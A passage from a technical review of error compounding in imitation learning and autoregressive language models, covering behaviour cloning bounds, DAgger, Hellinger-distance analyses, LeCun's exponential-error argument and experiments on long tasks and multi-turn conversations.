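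Ross and Bagnell's three-state example shows that the bound is tight. The learned policy's expected cost is $(1-\eta H)J(\pi^\star) + H^2\eta$. One set-up that produces this formula has a start state, a good state and a bad state (author's own reconstruction). The expert moves from the start to the good state and stays there. The learned policy takes the wrong action at the start with probability $H\eta$ and then incurs a cost of 1 at every step. The expert spends only one of its $H$ steps at the start, so the average disagreement is $\eta$. With 100 steps, an $\eta$ of 0.001 and an expert with zero cost, the policy goes wrong in one run out of ten and its expected cost is 10. If each disagreement cost 1 and had no further effect, the expected cost would be 0.1 (author's own arithmetic).

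Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example that Kääriäinen published in 2006, in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\eta)^{H+1}}{4\eta} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

This happens when a model is supposed to repeat the previous symbol of a two-symbol sequence but switches to the other with probability $\eta$. After a switch, every symbol is wrong until the next switch. At an $\eta$ of 0.001, the model makes on average 4.7 mistakes in 100 symbols and 284 in 1,000. If it receives the correct previous symbol each time, it averages 0.1 mistakes in 100 symbols and 1 in 1,000 (author's own arithmetic). These results concern the total loss over a trajectory, unlike the popular argument that multiplies a fixed chance of success at each token to get the chance of a text with no mistakes.

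### Learning to recover from mistakes

A mistake costs less if the policy can undo it. Suppose that a single wrong action, followed by the expert's actions for the rest of the trajectory, never adds more than $u$ to the total cost. Ross and colleagues prove that a policy with disagreement rate $\eta$ then has an expected cost of at most

$$J(\pi^\star) + uH\eta .$$

Here $\eta$ is the disagreement rate in the states that the learned policy visits, not those the expert visits. The bound follows from comparing runs in which the expert takes over after different numbers of steps. Postponing the takeover by one step lets the policy take one more action. That action differs from the expert's with probability $\eta$ on average, and when it does, it adds at most $u$. Adding up all $H$ postponements gives $uH\eta$.

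Behaviour cloning doesn't control this version of $\eta$, so Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The algorithm first trains a policy on the expert's trajectories. In each round, it runs the current policy, asks the expert which action it would take in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the dataset, and trains a new policy on the whole dataset. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$, at least one of the policies has a cost of at most $J(\pi^\star) + uH\eta_N$ plus a constant, where $\eta_N$ is the lowest average loss that any single policy in the class could achieve on the states visited in all $N$ rounds. The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss and unlimited trajectories in each round. In experiments with a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger performed better than earlier methods.

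DAgger helps in the three-state example only if some action leads from the bad state back to the good one. The expert would take that action, but its own records don't include it because the expert never enters the bad state. DAgger would collect these missing demonstrations. If no action leads back, as after a catastrophic step, $u$ is about $H$ and the guarantee is quadratic again.

DAgger also needs an expert available during training. For text, the expert must supply the right next token after whatever the model has written so far. A larger model could do this for a smaller one, but the people who wrote the text in a web corpus can't.

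### Counting whole trajectories as samples

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) overturned the expectation that behaviour cloning's error must grow quadratically with the horizon $H$. The older analysis has two steps. The first takes $n$ expert trajectories and a finite class $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's, and shows that the policy with the fewest disagreements has a disagreement rate of at most about $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. The second multiplies this rate by $H^2$. Each step is tight on its own, but the paper shows that training on log loss avoids the combined result.

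The log loss summed over a trajectory is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to all the expert's actions in it. Minimizing it is therefore maximum likelihood estimation, with each whole trajectory as one observation. Foster and colleagues measure the remaining error by the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over trajectories $o$,

$$D^2(P, Q) = \sum_{o} \left(\sqrt{P(o)} - \sqrt{Q(o)}\right)^2 .$$

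It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$D^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon doesn't appear in this bound, as a short proof shows. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the square root of the likelihood ratio $P^\pi(o)/P^{\pi^\star}(o)$ has expected value $1 - D^2/2$ over expert trajectories of any length. For $n$ independent trajectories, the expected product of these roots is $(1-D^2/2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds $e^{-nD^2/2}\,|\Pi|/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/|\Pi|$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy in the class has a product above its limit. The policy with the highest likelihood has a product of at least 1, because the expert's policy is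 in the class and has a product of 1. For that policy, $1 \le e^{-nD^2/2}\,|\Pi|/\delta$, and solving for $D^2$ gives the bound.

Ross and Bagnell's theorem still holds. It bounds the loss for a given error rate, while Foster and colleagues also bound the error rate that training reaches. In the three-state example, each expert trajectory contains the decisive first choice once. After $n$ trajectories, the trained policy may still go wrong there with probability about $1/n$. Averaged over $H$ steps, that is a disagreement rate $\eta$ of about $1/(nH)$, so $H^2\eta$ is about $H/n$ instead of $H^2/n$ (author's own arithmetic). The factor $H$ remains only because a failed trajectory can lose up to $H$. If we score each trajectory as a whole, from 0 to 1, the expected loss is about $1/n$ at any length.

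Foster and colleagues prove in general that if the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the expected loss is at most $4R \cdot D^2$, where $R$ is the range of the total score. The main step is to show that two policies are equally likely to disagree somewhere along a trajectory whichever of them generates it, because the trajectories coincide up to the first disagreement. We can therefore measure the error on the expert's trajectories and apply it to rollouts without an extra factor.

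The bound can still depend on the horizon $H$ through the size of the policy class $\Pi$. If a policy has separate parameters for every step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so its $\log|\Pi|$ need not grow with $H$. For classes that share parameters, Foster and colleagues prove that no method that queries the expert during training can improve on behaviour cloning in general, even if every mistake is recoverable. DAgger can still help when parameters aren't shared, or when the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but a wrong first action is easy to correct.

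For text, the guarantee on average quality is weaker because the expert is random: writers choose among many possible continuations. For any score between 0 and 1, Rohatgi and colleagues bound the model's shortfall by $D$ rather than $D^2$, so the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. If each step can add as much as 1 to the score, Foster and colleagues show that learning a random expert can require on the order of $H^2$ trajectories, even when the class contains only two policies. The requirement drops to order $H$ if no single action changes the expected final score by more than a constant.

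### Certifying a one-in-a-million event

For an event that the expert never produces, the faster rate of $1/n$ holds even if the expert is random. Let $A$ be the set of trajectories with a catastrophic step, and suppose that $A$ has zero probability under the expert. Each trajectory in $A$ then adds exactly its own probability under the learned policy to the squared Hellinger distance. These terms add up to the probability of $A$, so

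$$P^{\hat\pi}(A) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

This bound can be computed from only the size of the class and the number of trajectories, without the excess loss that the event bound based on KL divergence requires. But it assumes that the class contains the true distribution.

The number of trajectories is enormous. Take a class with $\log|\Pi|$ of 10 billion, about the size of the 2-bit LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion weights. To limit the event to one trajectory in a million, we need

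$$n = \frac{2 \times 10^{10}}{10^{-6}} = 2 \times 10^{16}$$

trajectories. At 1,000 tokens each, that is about 17 million times the 1.2 trillion tokens of the Amber dataset. If Amber consisted of 1.2 billion documents of this length, the bound on $D^2$ would be about 17, although $D^2$ can't exceed 2 (author's own arithmetic).

Here $n$ is the number of trajectories, not tokens. A dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens contains 1.2 billion trajectories of 1,000 tokens, but only 1.2 million trajectories of a million tokens. So for a fixed amount of text, the bound gets worse in proportion to the trajectory length $H$, even though $H$ doesn't appear in the formula. The martingale bounds do depend on the number of tokens, but they limit only the average loss on real contexts.

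A real model may need far less data than this, because the theorem covers every class of the given size. Evaluators could also test the finished model directly. About three million independent rollouts without the event would support the same limit with 95 per cent confidence (author's own arithmetic).

The guarantee weakens gradually if the expert occasionally produces the event. If the expert produces it at rate $a$ and the model at rate $b$, then $|\sqrt{a} - \sqrt{b}|$ is at most $D$. For example, if $a$ and $D^2$ are both one in a million, the model's rate is at most four in a million (author's arithmetic).

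### Experiments with games and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested their theory with neural networks as experts. For each task, they recorded the expert's trajectories, trained a new network with the same architecture on them, and compared the two networks' average scores. Using the same architecture ensured that the class contained the expert. They scaled the scores so that the expert's average was at most 1 at every horizon.

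Two of the tasks were Walker2d, in which a simulated figure learns to walk, and the Atari game Beamrider. As the horizon increased from 50 to 500 steps, the gap between expert and imitator stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider. Foster and colleagues suggest this is because longer trajectories contain more examples of states and actions. In a third task, steering a car around obstacles, the imitator did slightly worse at longer horizons.

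The result was less clear on the language task. A small transformer had to complete a sequence of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the correct order. It scored 1 for a valid sequence and 0 otherwise. For a fixed number of training sequences, the imitator's shortfall increased with the length of the completion.

Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, since longer bracket sequences require a more complex policy, which is harder to learn. As evidence, they computed the product of the norms of the expert's weight matrices, a rough indicator of complexity. This product increased with length for the brackets, but much less for the car. The explanation is compatible with the theory, but the evidence is indirect. Natural language may well resemble the brackets more than the walking figure, because a longer text also has to stay consistent with more earlier material.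 The cause matters little to the user of such a model, because longer completions were less reliable regardless.

They also checked whether the Hellinger distance measures performance well. In one training run on Walker2d, both the estimated distance and the log loss on held-out trajectories closely tracked the imitator's score. When they trained with squared error instead, policies with roughly the same held-out loss had different scores, but the Hellinger distance was still a good indicator of the score.

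### When no model in the class is right

All these guarantees assume that some policy in the class matches the expert exactly. A transformer of fixed size is unlikely to match the distribution of all text on the internet. This kind of mismatch, called misspecification, also occurs when a small model learns from a larger one, or when a policy has less information than the expert.

Training may also fail to find the best policy in the class. Foster and colleagues' bound for a deterministic expert then grows roughly in proportion to the gap in log loss from the best policy, measured in nats per trajectory, with no factor of $H$. Keeping this gap small is a strict requirement for long texts, because a gap of 0.001 nats per trajectory is only a millionth of a nat per token over 1,000 tokens (author's own arithmetic).

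To study misspecification, Rohatgi and colleagues compare the trained model with the best one in the class. They look for guarantees of the form

$$D^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}\big) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2\big(P^{\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}\big) + \text{statistical error},$$

in which the statistical error vanishes as $n$ grows. The approximation factor $C$ doesn't matter if the class contains the truth, because the minimum is then zero. Otherwise, they show, $C$ grows with the horizon for next-token training with log loss. In some classes the best model has a squared distance of $\kappa$, but training selects one with a squared distance of order $\kappa H$, until it reaches a constant. There may even be no finite $C$, because training rejects any model that gives zero probability to a text that occurs, however good it is otherwise.

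An example shows how error can grow with length (author's own construction and arithmetic). In a corpus, 999 of every 1,000 documents record the tosses of a fair coin, and the rest repeat a single letter. A marker at the start of each document shows which kind it is. The model class contains two models. Model A correctly gives heads a probability of 0.5 but gives the repeated letter a probability of only 0.01 at each position. Model B gives the repeated letter a probability of 1 but gives heads a probability of 0.54.

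| Tokens per document | Excess loss of A (nats per document) | Excess loss of B | Squared Hellinger distance of A | Squared Hellinger distance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 0.002 | 1.1 |

Model B has the lower log loss at every length, so training selects it, but model A goes wrong in only one document out of 1,000. In coin records of 1,000 tosses, model B writes more than 520 heads 89 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a fair coin. The squared Hellinger distance of B is 8 times that of A for 10 tokens and about 550 times for 1,000. The log loss of A keeps growing with length because every further letter adds 4.6 nats. Its Hellinger distance stays the same because a document that is already completely wrong can't add more to it.

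Rohatgi and colleagues prove that $C$ is at most of order $(H \log W)/\delta$ if every model in the class gives each token at least $1/W$ of its true probability. They also found two ways to improve this bound, though neither removes the factor $H$. Training several models on separate parts of the data, then choosing among them by a different criterion, removes the $1/\delta$. If the expert's probabilities are available, as they are when a small model learns from a larger one, mixing a small share of them into the learner's predictions during training replaces $\log W$ with a logarithm of $H$ and $n$.

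### The barrier for per-token losses

A different loss wouldn't solve the problem if it is still a sum over tokens. Suppose we replace log loss in the 1,000-token coin example with the squared Hellinger distance of each single-token prediction. The sum would be about 1.8 for model A and 1.6 for model B, so training would still select B (author's own arithmetic).

Rohatgi and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their result covers any method that chooses the model's predictions one step at a time, based on the expert's predictions up to that step and the choices already made. For every such method, even with unlimited data, there is an expert for which the expected squared distance is at least of order $H$ times the best possible.

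The proof uses a model class with separate parameters for every step, unlike a transformer, and the best model in that class has a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$. At 100 steps that is about $10^{-30}$, so multiplying it by 100 would do no harm (author's own arithmetic). The theorem rules out a general guarantee with a smaller factor, but it doesn't show that language models lose a factor of $H$ in practice.

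The training data contain enough information to avoid the loss. A method from statistics, the $\rho$-estimator, compares pairs of models by the ratio of the probabilities they give to each whole trajectory. It converts this ratio to a number between $-1$ and $1$, so no single trajectory can dominate the comparison. In the coin example, the rare letter documents would have little influence, and the method would choose model A. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that $C$ does not grow with the horizon under this method. However, the method has to search for the model that does best in its worst comparison with a rival, which is impractical for large classes of models.

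They also show that no fast method can do nearly as well for autoregressive linear models, which compute each token's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. For this class, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep $C$ constant, or even keep it growing more slowly than every power of $H$. The result depends on a standard assumption in cryptography that finding a hidden pattern in noisy parity bits is computationally infeasible.

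When there are only two possible tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues can still reduce the factor moderately, from $H$ to order $H/K$, by learning the text in blocks of $K$ tokens. The running time is polynomial for any fixed $K$ but increases steeply with $K$. They leave open whether a polynomial-time method could achieve a factor such as $\sqrt{H}$.

### Why the choice of distance changes the answer

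Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, reach a different conclusion by measuring error with the KL divergence between whole-sequence distributions. They assume that no model understates the logarithm of a token's true probability by more than $G$. For a class that uses the same policy at every step, training on log loss then satisfies, for any $\kappa > 0$ and up to constants,

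$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\pi^\star} \,\|\, P^{\hat\pi}\big) \lesssim (1+\kappa)\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\pi^\star}\,\|\,P^{\pi}\big) + \frac{(1+\kappa)^2}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{(HG+1)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The approximation factor doesn't depend on $H$, but the estimation error, which comes from limited data, does. Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $H$ on the estimation error, so a better method couldn't remove this dependence. The table compares the two analyses as Xu and colleagues summarize them. $\Pi_0$ is the set of policies available at a single step, and the entries omit constants.

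| Distance | Approximation factor | Estimation error, shared parameters | Estimation error, separate parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger | $H$ | $\log\lvert\Pi_0\rvert/n$ | $H\log\lvert\Pi_0\rvert/n$ |
| Joint KL | constant | $H\log\lvert\Pi_0\rvert/n$ | $H\log(H\lvert\Pi_0\rvert)/n$ |

The difference comes from the chain rule, which makes the joint KL divergence equal to the sum of the expected divergences at each step. So with enough data, next-token training finds the model with the lowest joint KL. Squared Hellinger distances don't add up this way. Their sum over the steps can be up to $H$ times the distance between the whole sequences, so a method that makes the sum small can miss a model whose whole-sequence distance is much smaller.

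In the coin example, training chooses model B. This is the best model by joint KL, so by that measure training has made no error, but by Hellinger distance it is about 550 times worse than the best model. The two analyses differ only in what they compare model B with.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the factor of $H$ is an artifact of the Hellinger distance. They prefer joint KL because it matches the training objective and because more data can reduce an estimation error but not an approximation error. Those are good reasons for studying log loss, but the Hellinger distance can bound the probability of rare events more tightly. If an event never occurs in the data, model A's squared Hellinger distance of 0.002 limits the probability the model gives it to 0.2 per cent, while the model's joint KL of 4.6 nats allows up to 99 per cent (author's own arithmetic).

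A constant approximation factor also doesn't keep the error small, because the lowest joint KL in the class usually grows with length, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Even an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token makes the KL event bound useless for texts of 1,000 tokens.

More trajectories don't reduce this approximation error under either distance. With a factor of $H$, limiting an event's probability to one in a million in 1,000-token texts would require the best model in the class to have a squared Hellinger distance of about one billionth (author's arithmetic, ignoring constants). Nobody knows how close any real class of models comes to that.

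## Are long outputs and conversations bound to go wrong?

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, made the best-known argument about length and error in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). It is much simpler than the theorems on imitation learning. He claimed on a slide that autoregressive language models, which write one token after another, "are doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) cites a version of that slide from a debate in March 2023.

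### LeCun's argument

Picture all possible token sequences as a tree, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Let $e$ be the probability that any given token takes the text outside the smaller tree. LeCun concludes that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n .$$

If $e$ is 1 per cent, this is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000 (author's arithmetic). He infers that such models can't be made factual or non-toxic without a major redesign. He prefers a design that predicts the results of possible action sequences before choosing one, and applies safety costs to the whole predicted trajectory.

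Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists the assumptions behind it:

- The error probability is the same at every token.
- Errors are independent of one another.
- No error can be undone.

LeCun has acknowledged at least one of these. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he called independence a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

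The same formula can also support an optimistic conclusion. Sinha and colleagues solve it for the number of steps that a model completes with probability $s$, if it gets each step right with probability $p$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the length at which the model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693 (author's own arithmetic). A gain of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore mean a tenfold gain in length. Sinha and colleagues use the assumptions only to illustrate this point, and the assumptions don't hold in their experiments.

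### Does every token carry the same risk?

A more general formula holds without any of the three assumptions. Let the hazard rate $h_t$ be the probability that token $t$ takes the text outside the tree of correct answers, given that no earlier token has. By the chain rule, the text is still inside after $n$ tokens with probability

$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n).$$

This is LeCun's formula if the hazard rate is constant. If the rate falls quickly enough, the decay is no longer exponential. For example, if $h_t = 1/(t+100)$, which starts at about 1 per cent, the product simplifies to $100/(n+100)$. After 1,000 tokens, 9 per cent of texts are still correct, about 2,000 times as many as with a constant rate of 1 per cent (author's own arithmetic).

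The hazard rate is also lower than the rate of wrong tokens, because a text leaves the tree only when no correct answer can follow. LeCun's conclusion depends on how high the hazard rate is for real models and whether it falls as a text gets longer. His formula assumes the rate stays constant, and we can't determine either its level or its trend from a measured error rate for single tokens.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens carry almost no risk. They divide a text of $n$ tokens into $k$ key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and the rest, which are largely settled by grammar and the surrounding words. Their two-rate model is

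$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

They assume that $e_{\text{non}}$ approaches zero as the context grows, so the result depends on how fast $k$ grows with length. The table shows three possibilities for a text of 10,000 tokens, with $e_{\text{key}}$ at 1 per cent and $e_{\text{non}}$ at zero (author's own arithmetic).

| Number of key tokens | $k$ | Probability that the text is correct |
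|---|---|---|
| 9 per cent of all tokens | 900 | 0.01% |
| Square root of the length | 100 | 37% |
| Never more than 20 | 20 | 82% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect $k$ to grow more slowly than $n$, and perhaps to stop growing, since even a book-length argument may rest on a limited number of critical decisions. However, their main evidence is Fang and colleagues' finding that about 9 per cent of tokens benefit strongly from distant text, and Arbuzov and colleagues describe this share as stable. A stable share makes $k$ proportional to $n$, as in the first row, where the decay is slower than LeCun's but still exponential.

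A token that depends on distant text also doesn't necessarily do harm when it is wrong, while leaving out the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning even if nearby text is enough to predict the word. The ordinary tokens also matter more than the model assumes if their error rate doesn't fall to zero. At an error rate of 0.001 per cent, they would spoil about 9 per cent of texts that each contain 9,100 of them (author's own arithmetic).

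The other evidence comes from majority voting, in which a model solves a problem several times and the most common answer is used. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. Arbuzov and colleagues think that if errors compounded uniformly, the repeated attempts would fail too. But voting can succeed even if most attempts fail, as long as the wrong answers differ. If 30 per cent of attempts give the right number and the rest are spread over dozens of wrong ones, the right number is usually the most common. The gain is therefore compatible with a constant error rate per token.

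Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on a single benchmark. The model identifies what we would need to measure, but it doesn't establish how reliability depends on length.

### Are errors independent?

For the same average error rate, more texts are free of errors when the errors are concentrated in a few texts than when they occur independently. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's texts are wrong at every token and the rest have no errors. The average error rate is 1 per cent per token, but 99 per cent of texts are correct at any length. If errors were independent and had the same average rate, almost no text of 1,000 tokens would be correct (author's own arithmetic).

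Arbuzov and colleagues expect errors to cluster in this way. In their account, a mistake at a key token commits the model to a wrong line of thought, and later tokens stay consistent with the mistake, so the output is fluent but wrong.

Exponential decay doesn't require independence, though. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, assumes that every new token has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of making an acceptable text unacceptable, whatever came before. An output of $L$ tokens is then acceptable with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon L}$. The theorem also assumes that later tokens can never bring a text closer to the target answer, so it still assumes that errors are permanent.

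Dependence between tokens can add a further loss, because an earlier error can make later tokens worse. Majumdar describes this dependence with a dependency kernel, a table of the mutual information between each pair of tokens in the target text, given the prompt and all the other tokens. In code, most of the dependence is between nearby tokens, such as matching brackets, so the large entries form a band around the diagonal. In a poem, rhyme and tone connect distant lines, so the kernel is dense.

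Majumdar assumes that an error makes a later token worse in proportion to the kernel entry connecting them. Under this assumption, the further loss must grow exponentially with length if the kernel is dense. If the kernel is banded, the theorem limits the loss to at most exponential growth. Majumdar interprets this as formalizing the idea that code is more robust to early errors than poetry.

The theorem is weaker than this reading suggests. As Majumdar notes, the further loss can't grow faster than exponentially for any kernel. The banded case is therefore better only if the constant in its exponent is small, and the theorem doesn't give a value for that constant. Also, in programs, a wrong assumption in the first function can break a call hundreds of lines later.

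Majumdar calculated a simpler version of the kernel, without conditioning on the other tokens, for 32-token stretches from five benchmarks. The tables for code and mathematics were banded or block-shaped, while those for news summaries and stories were dense, with smaller entries. These results support the description of how the tasks differ, but they don't measure how errors spread in a model's output.

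### Can a model undo an error?

Miranda proposes replacing permanent errors with a chain of two states, on track and off track. An on-track text goes off track with probability $e$ at each token, and an off-track text returns with probability $r$. If it starts on track, the probability that it is on track after $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{r}{r+e} + \frac{e}{r+e}\,(1-e-r)^n .$$

Only the second term shrinks with length. With an error rate of 1 per cent and a recovery rate of 20 per cent, the first term is 0.2/0.21, or about 95 per cent. The table shows how much recovery changes the result at this error rate (author's own arithmetic).

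| Chance of recovery per token | On track after 100 tokens | On track after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% |

The earlier example of a model that repeats the previous symbol corresponds to the row with equal error and recovery rates, where the model ends up right half the time.

The 95 per cent is the chance that the text is on track at a given moment. The chance that a 1,000-token text never goes off track is still about 0.00004. The model makes about ten errors on average in a text of that length, each lasting about five tokens (author's own arithmetic). The 95 per cent figure is the relevant one for a calculation in which only the final answer counts, but the chance of never going off track may matter more if someone acts on each sentence as it appears.

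Miranda offers the chain as a hypothesis to test against LeCun's formula, particularly for models that work with a verifier such as a proof checker. The 20 per cent recovery rate is illustrative rather than measured.

Reasoning models provide the simplest evidence that models can recover from errors. They write out intermediate steps before answering, and they can reach a wrong result, detect it and replace it. When this happens, the chance of a correct final answer falls and then rises, which would be impossible if every error were permanent. Arbuzov and colleagues describe such self-correction as routine.

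But we can't tell from one example of a repaired mistake how often models notice their mistakes. Finished text contains few demonstrations of such repairs, but reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own attempts, can teach the skill without them. Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers proposed reinforcement learning in 2015 for a token-level version of this problem.

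Software around the model can also catch errors by checking each intermediate result and asking for another attempt if the check fails. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a loop that keeps the first result to pass the check and gives up on the task after $R$ rejections. Suppose that as long as all earlier results are correct, the check rejects an attempt with probability at most $\rho$, and at most a share $\alpha$ of accepted results are wrong. All $N$ steps are then correct with probability at least

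$$\big[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\big]^N .$$

More attempts shrink $\rho^R$ but leave $\alpha$ unchanged, because the loop keeps any wrong result that passes the check. If nothing later repairs such results, success falls exponentially with $N$, as in LeCun's formula with $\alpha$ in place of $e$. A verifier therefore helps with long tasks only if it rarely accepts a wrong result. In the paper's hypothetical example, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts and the loop allows 12 attempts per step. If $\alpha$ is 0.0002, the guaranteed success rate is above 95.6 per cent. If $\alpha$ were 0.01, the guarantee would drop to 36 per cent (author's own arithmetic).

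### When a step cannot be undone

A catastrophic step is by definition one that cannot be recovered from, so LeCun's formula applies to it whenever its hazard rate is constant. At a rate of one in 100,000 per step, the probability of at least one catastrophic step is 1 per cent over 1,000 steps, 9.5 per cent over 10,000 and 63 per cent over 100,000. Keeping that probability below 1 per cent over 10,000 steps requires a rate of about one in a million per step (author's own arithmetic).

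Without independence, the risk could be only slightly higher than 9.5 per cent, because the probability of at least one catastrophic step is never more than the sum of the probabilities at each step, which is 10 per cent for 10,000 steps. If catastrophic steps tend to occur together in the same few trajectories, the risk per trajectory is lower than 9.5 per cent.

A repairable error can also become permanent. In the chain with 1 per cent error and 20 per cent recovery, the text is off track about 5 per cent of the time. If each off-track token has a 0.1 per cent chance of making the damage permanent, for example because a user acts on a wrong dose before the model corrects it, the hazard rate is about 0.00005 per token. Over 10,000 tokens, about 38 per cent of texts would end in permanent damage, even though the model repairs more than 99 per cent of its errors (author's own arithmetic).

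### A model's own errors in its context

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to measure how well models carry out a long task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers between $-99$ and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The score measures only whether the arithmetic is right, so the results concern quality and not harmful content.

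They first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, using one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a correct record in fewer than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for the share of correct runs to fall below half (author's own arithmetic).

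Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs got longer. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried forward from earlier turns don't fully explain the decline.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones with a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still below its initial level, which they attribute to the longer context. It fell further as they put more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning.

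The two effects responded differently to model size. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is related to learning from examples in the prompt. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may also continue a pattern of its own mistakes.

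Self-conditioning makes further errors more likely after the first one, so errors are not independent and their rate is not constant. An average error rate over all turns therefore overstates the risk for a run with no errors so far and understates it for a run that already contains one.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers at all, which suggests that the models ignored their mistakes rather than repairing them. Removing earlier turns from the context also reduced the effect in models without such training, whereas telling them to check their answers didn't fully remove it. Ignoring old answers works in this task because the prompt and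 the list of words contain everything the model needs.

A second test gave models all the words in a single turn and measured how many they could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up at most six. The last column shows each reasoning model's result as an error rate per step under LeCun's assumptions (author's own arithmetic).

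| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The implied rates are useful only for comparing the models, since a model may correct several slips before it gives a total. They do show that models that write one token after another could stay accurate over hundreds or thousands of steps. But addition is an unusually clean task. Sinha and colleagues describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where the right plan may be unclear.

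### When users explain a task bit by bit

In a conversation, a model may have to start work before it has all the information. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces. The first piece of each instruction gave the general request, and each later piece added one detail. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The tasks included writing code, querying databases, solving school mathematics problems and summarizing documents.

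Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, with ten runs for each instruction and setting. When the models received an instruction in pieces over several turns, their performance was 39 per cent lower on average than when they received it whole. The paper also gives averages of 90 per cent for single-turn and 65 per cent for multi-turn performance. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so rewording the instructions explains little of the drop.

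Most of the drop in performance came from inconsistency. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi compared a model's near-best score (the 90th percentile) with its near-worst (the 10th percentile). In conversations, the near-best score fell by 16 per cent on average, while the gap between the two scores more than doubled, to about 50 points. A model that could solve a problem in one run of a conversation often failed to solve it in another.

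They trace the failures partly to models proposing complete solutions before they had all the requirements, filling the gaps with assumptions and then relying too heavily on their earlier attempts. This resembles self-conditioning, but written reasoning didn't help here. Scores for the two reasoning models in the test, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as those for the other models. R1's score on the database task, for example, fell from 92.1 to 31.5.

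The two experiments probably differ in what the model has to keep from earlier turns. In the addition task, it can start again from complete information. In these conversations, it has to keep the user's requirements while discarding its own wrong guesses. Laban and Hayashi think that long answers make it harder to tell the requirements from the guesses.

Repeating the user's information recovered some of the loss. The table shows average scores on four tasks for two models.

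| Setting | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Each turn repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final summary | 66.5 | 76.6 |

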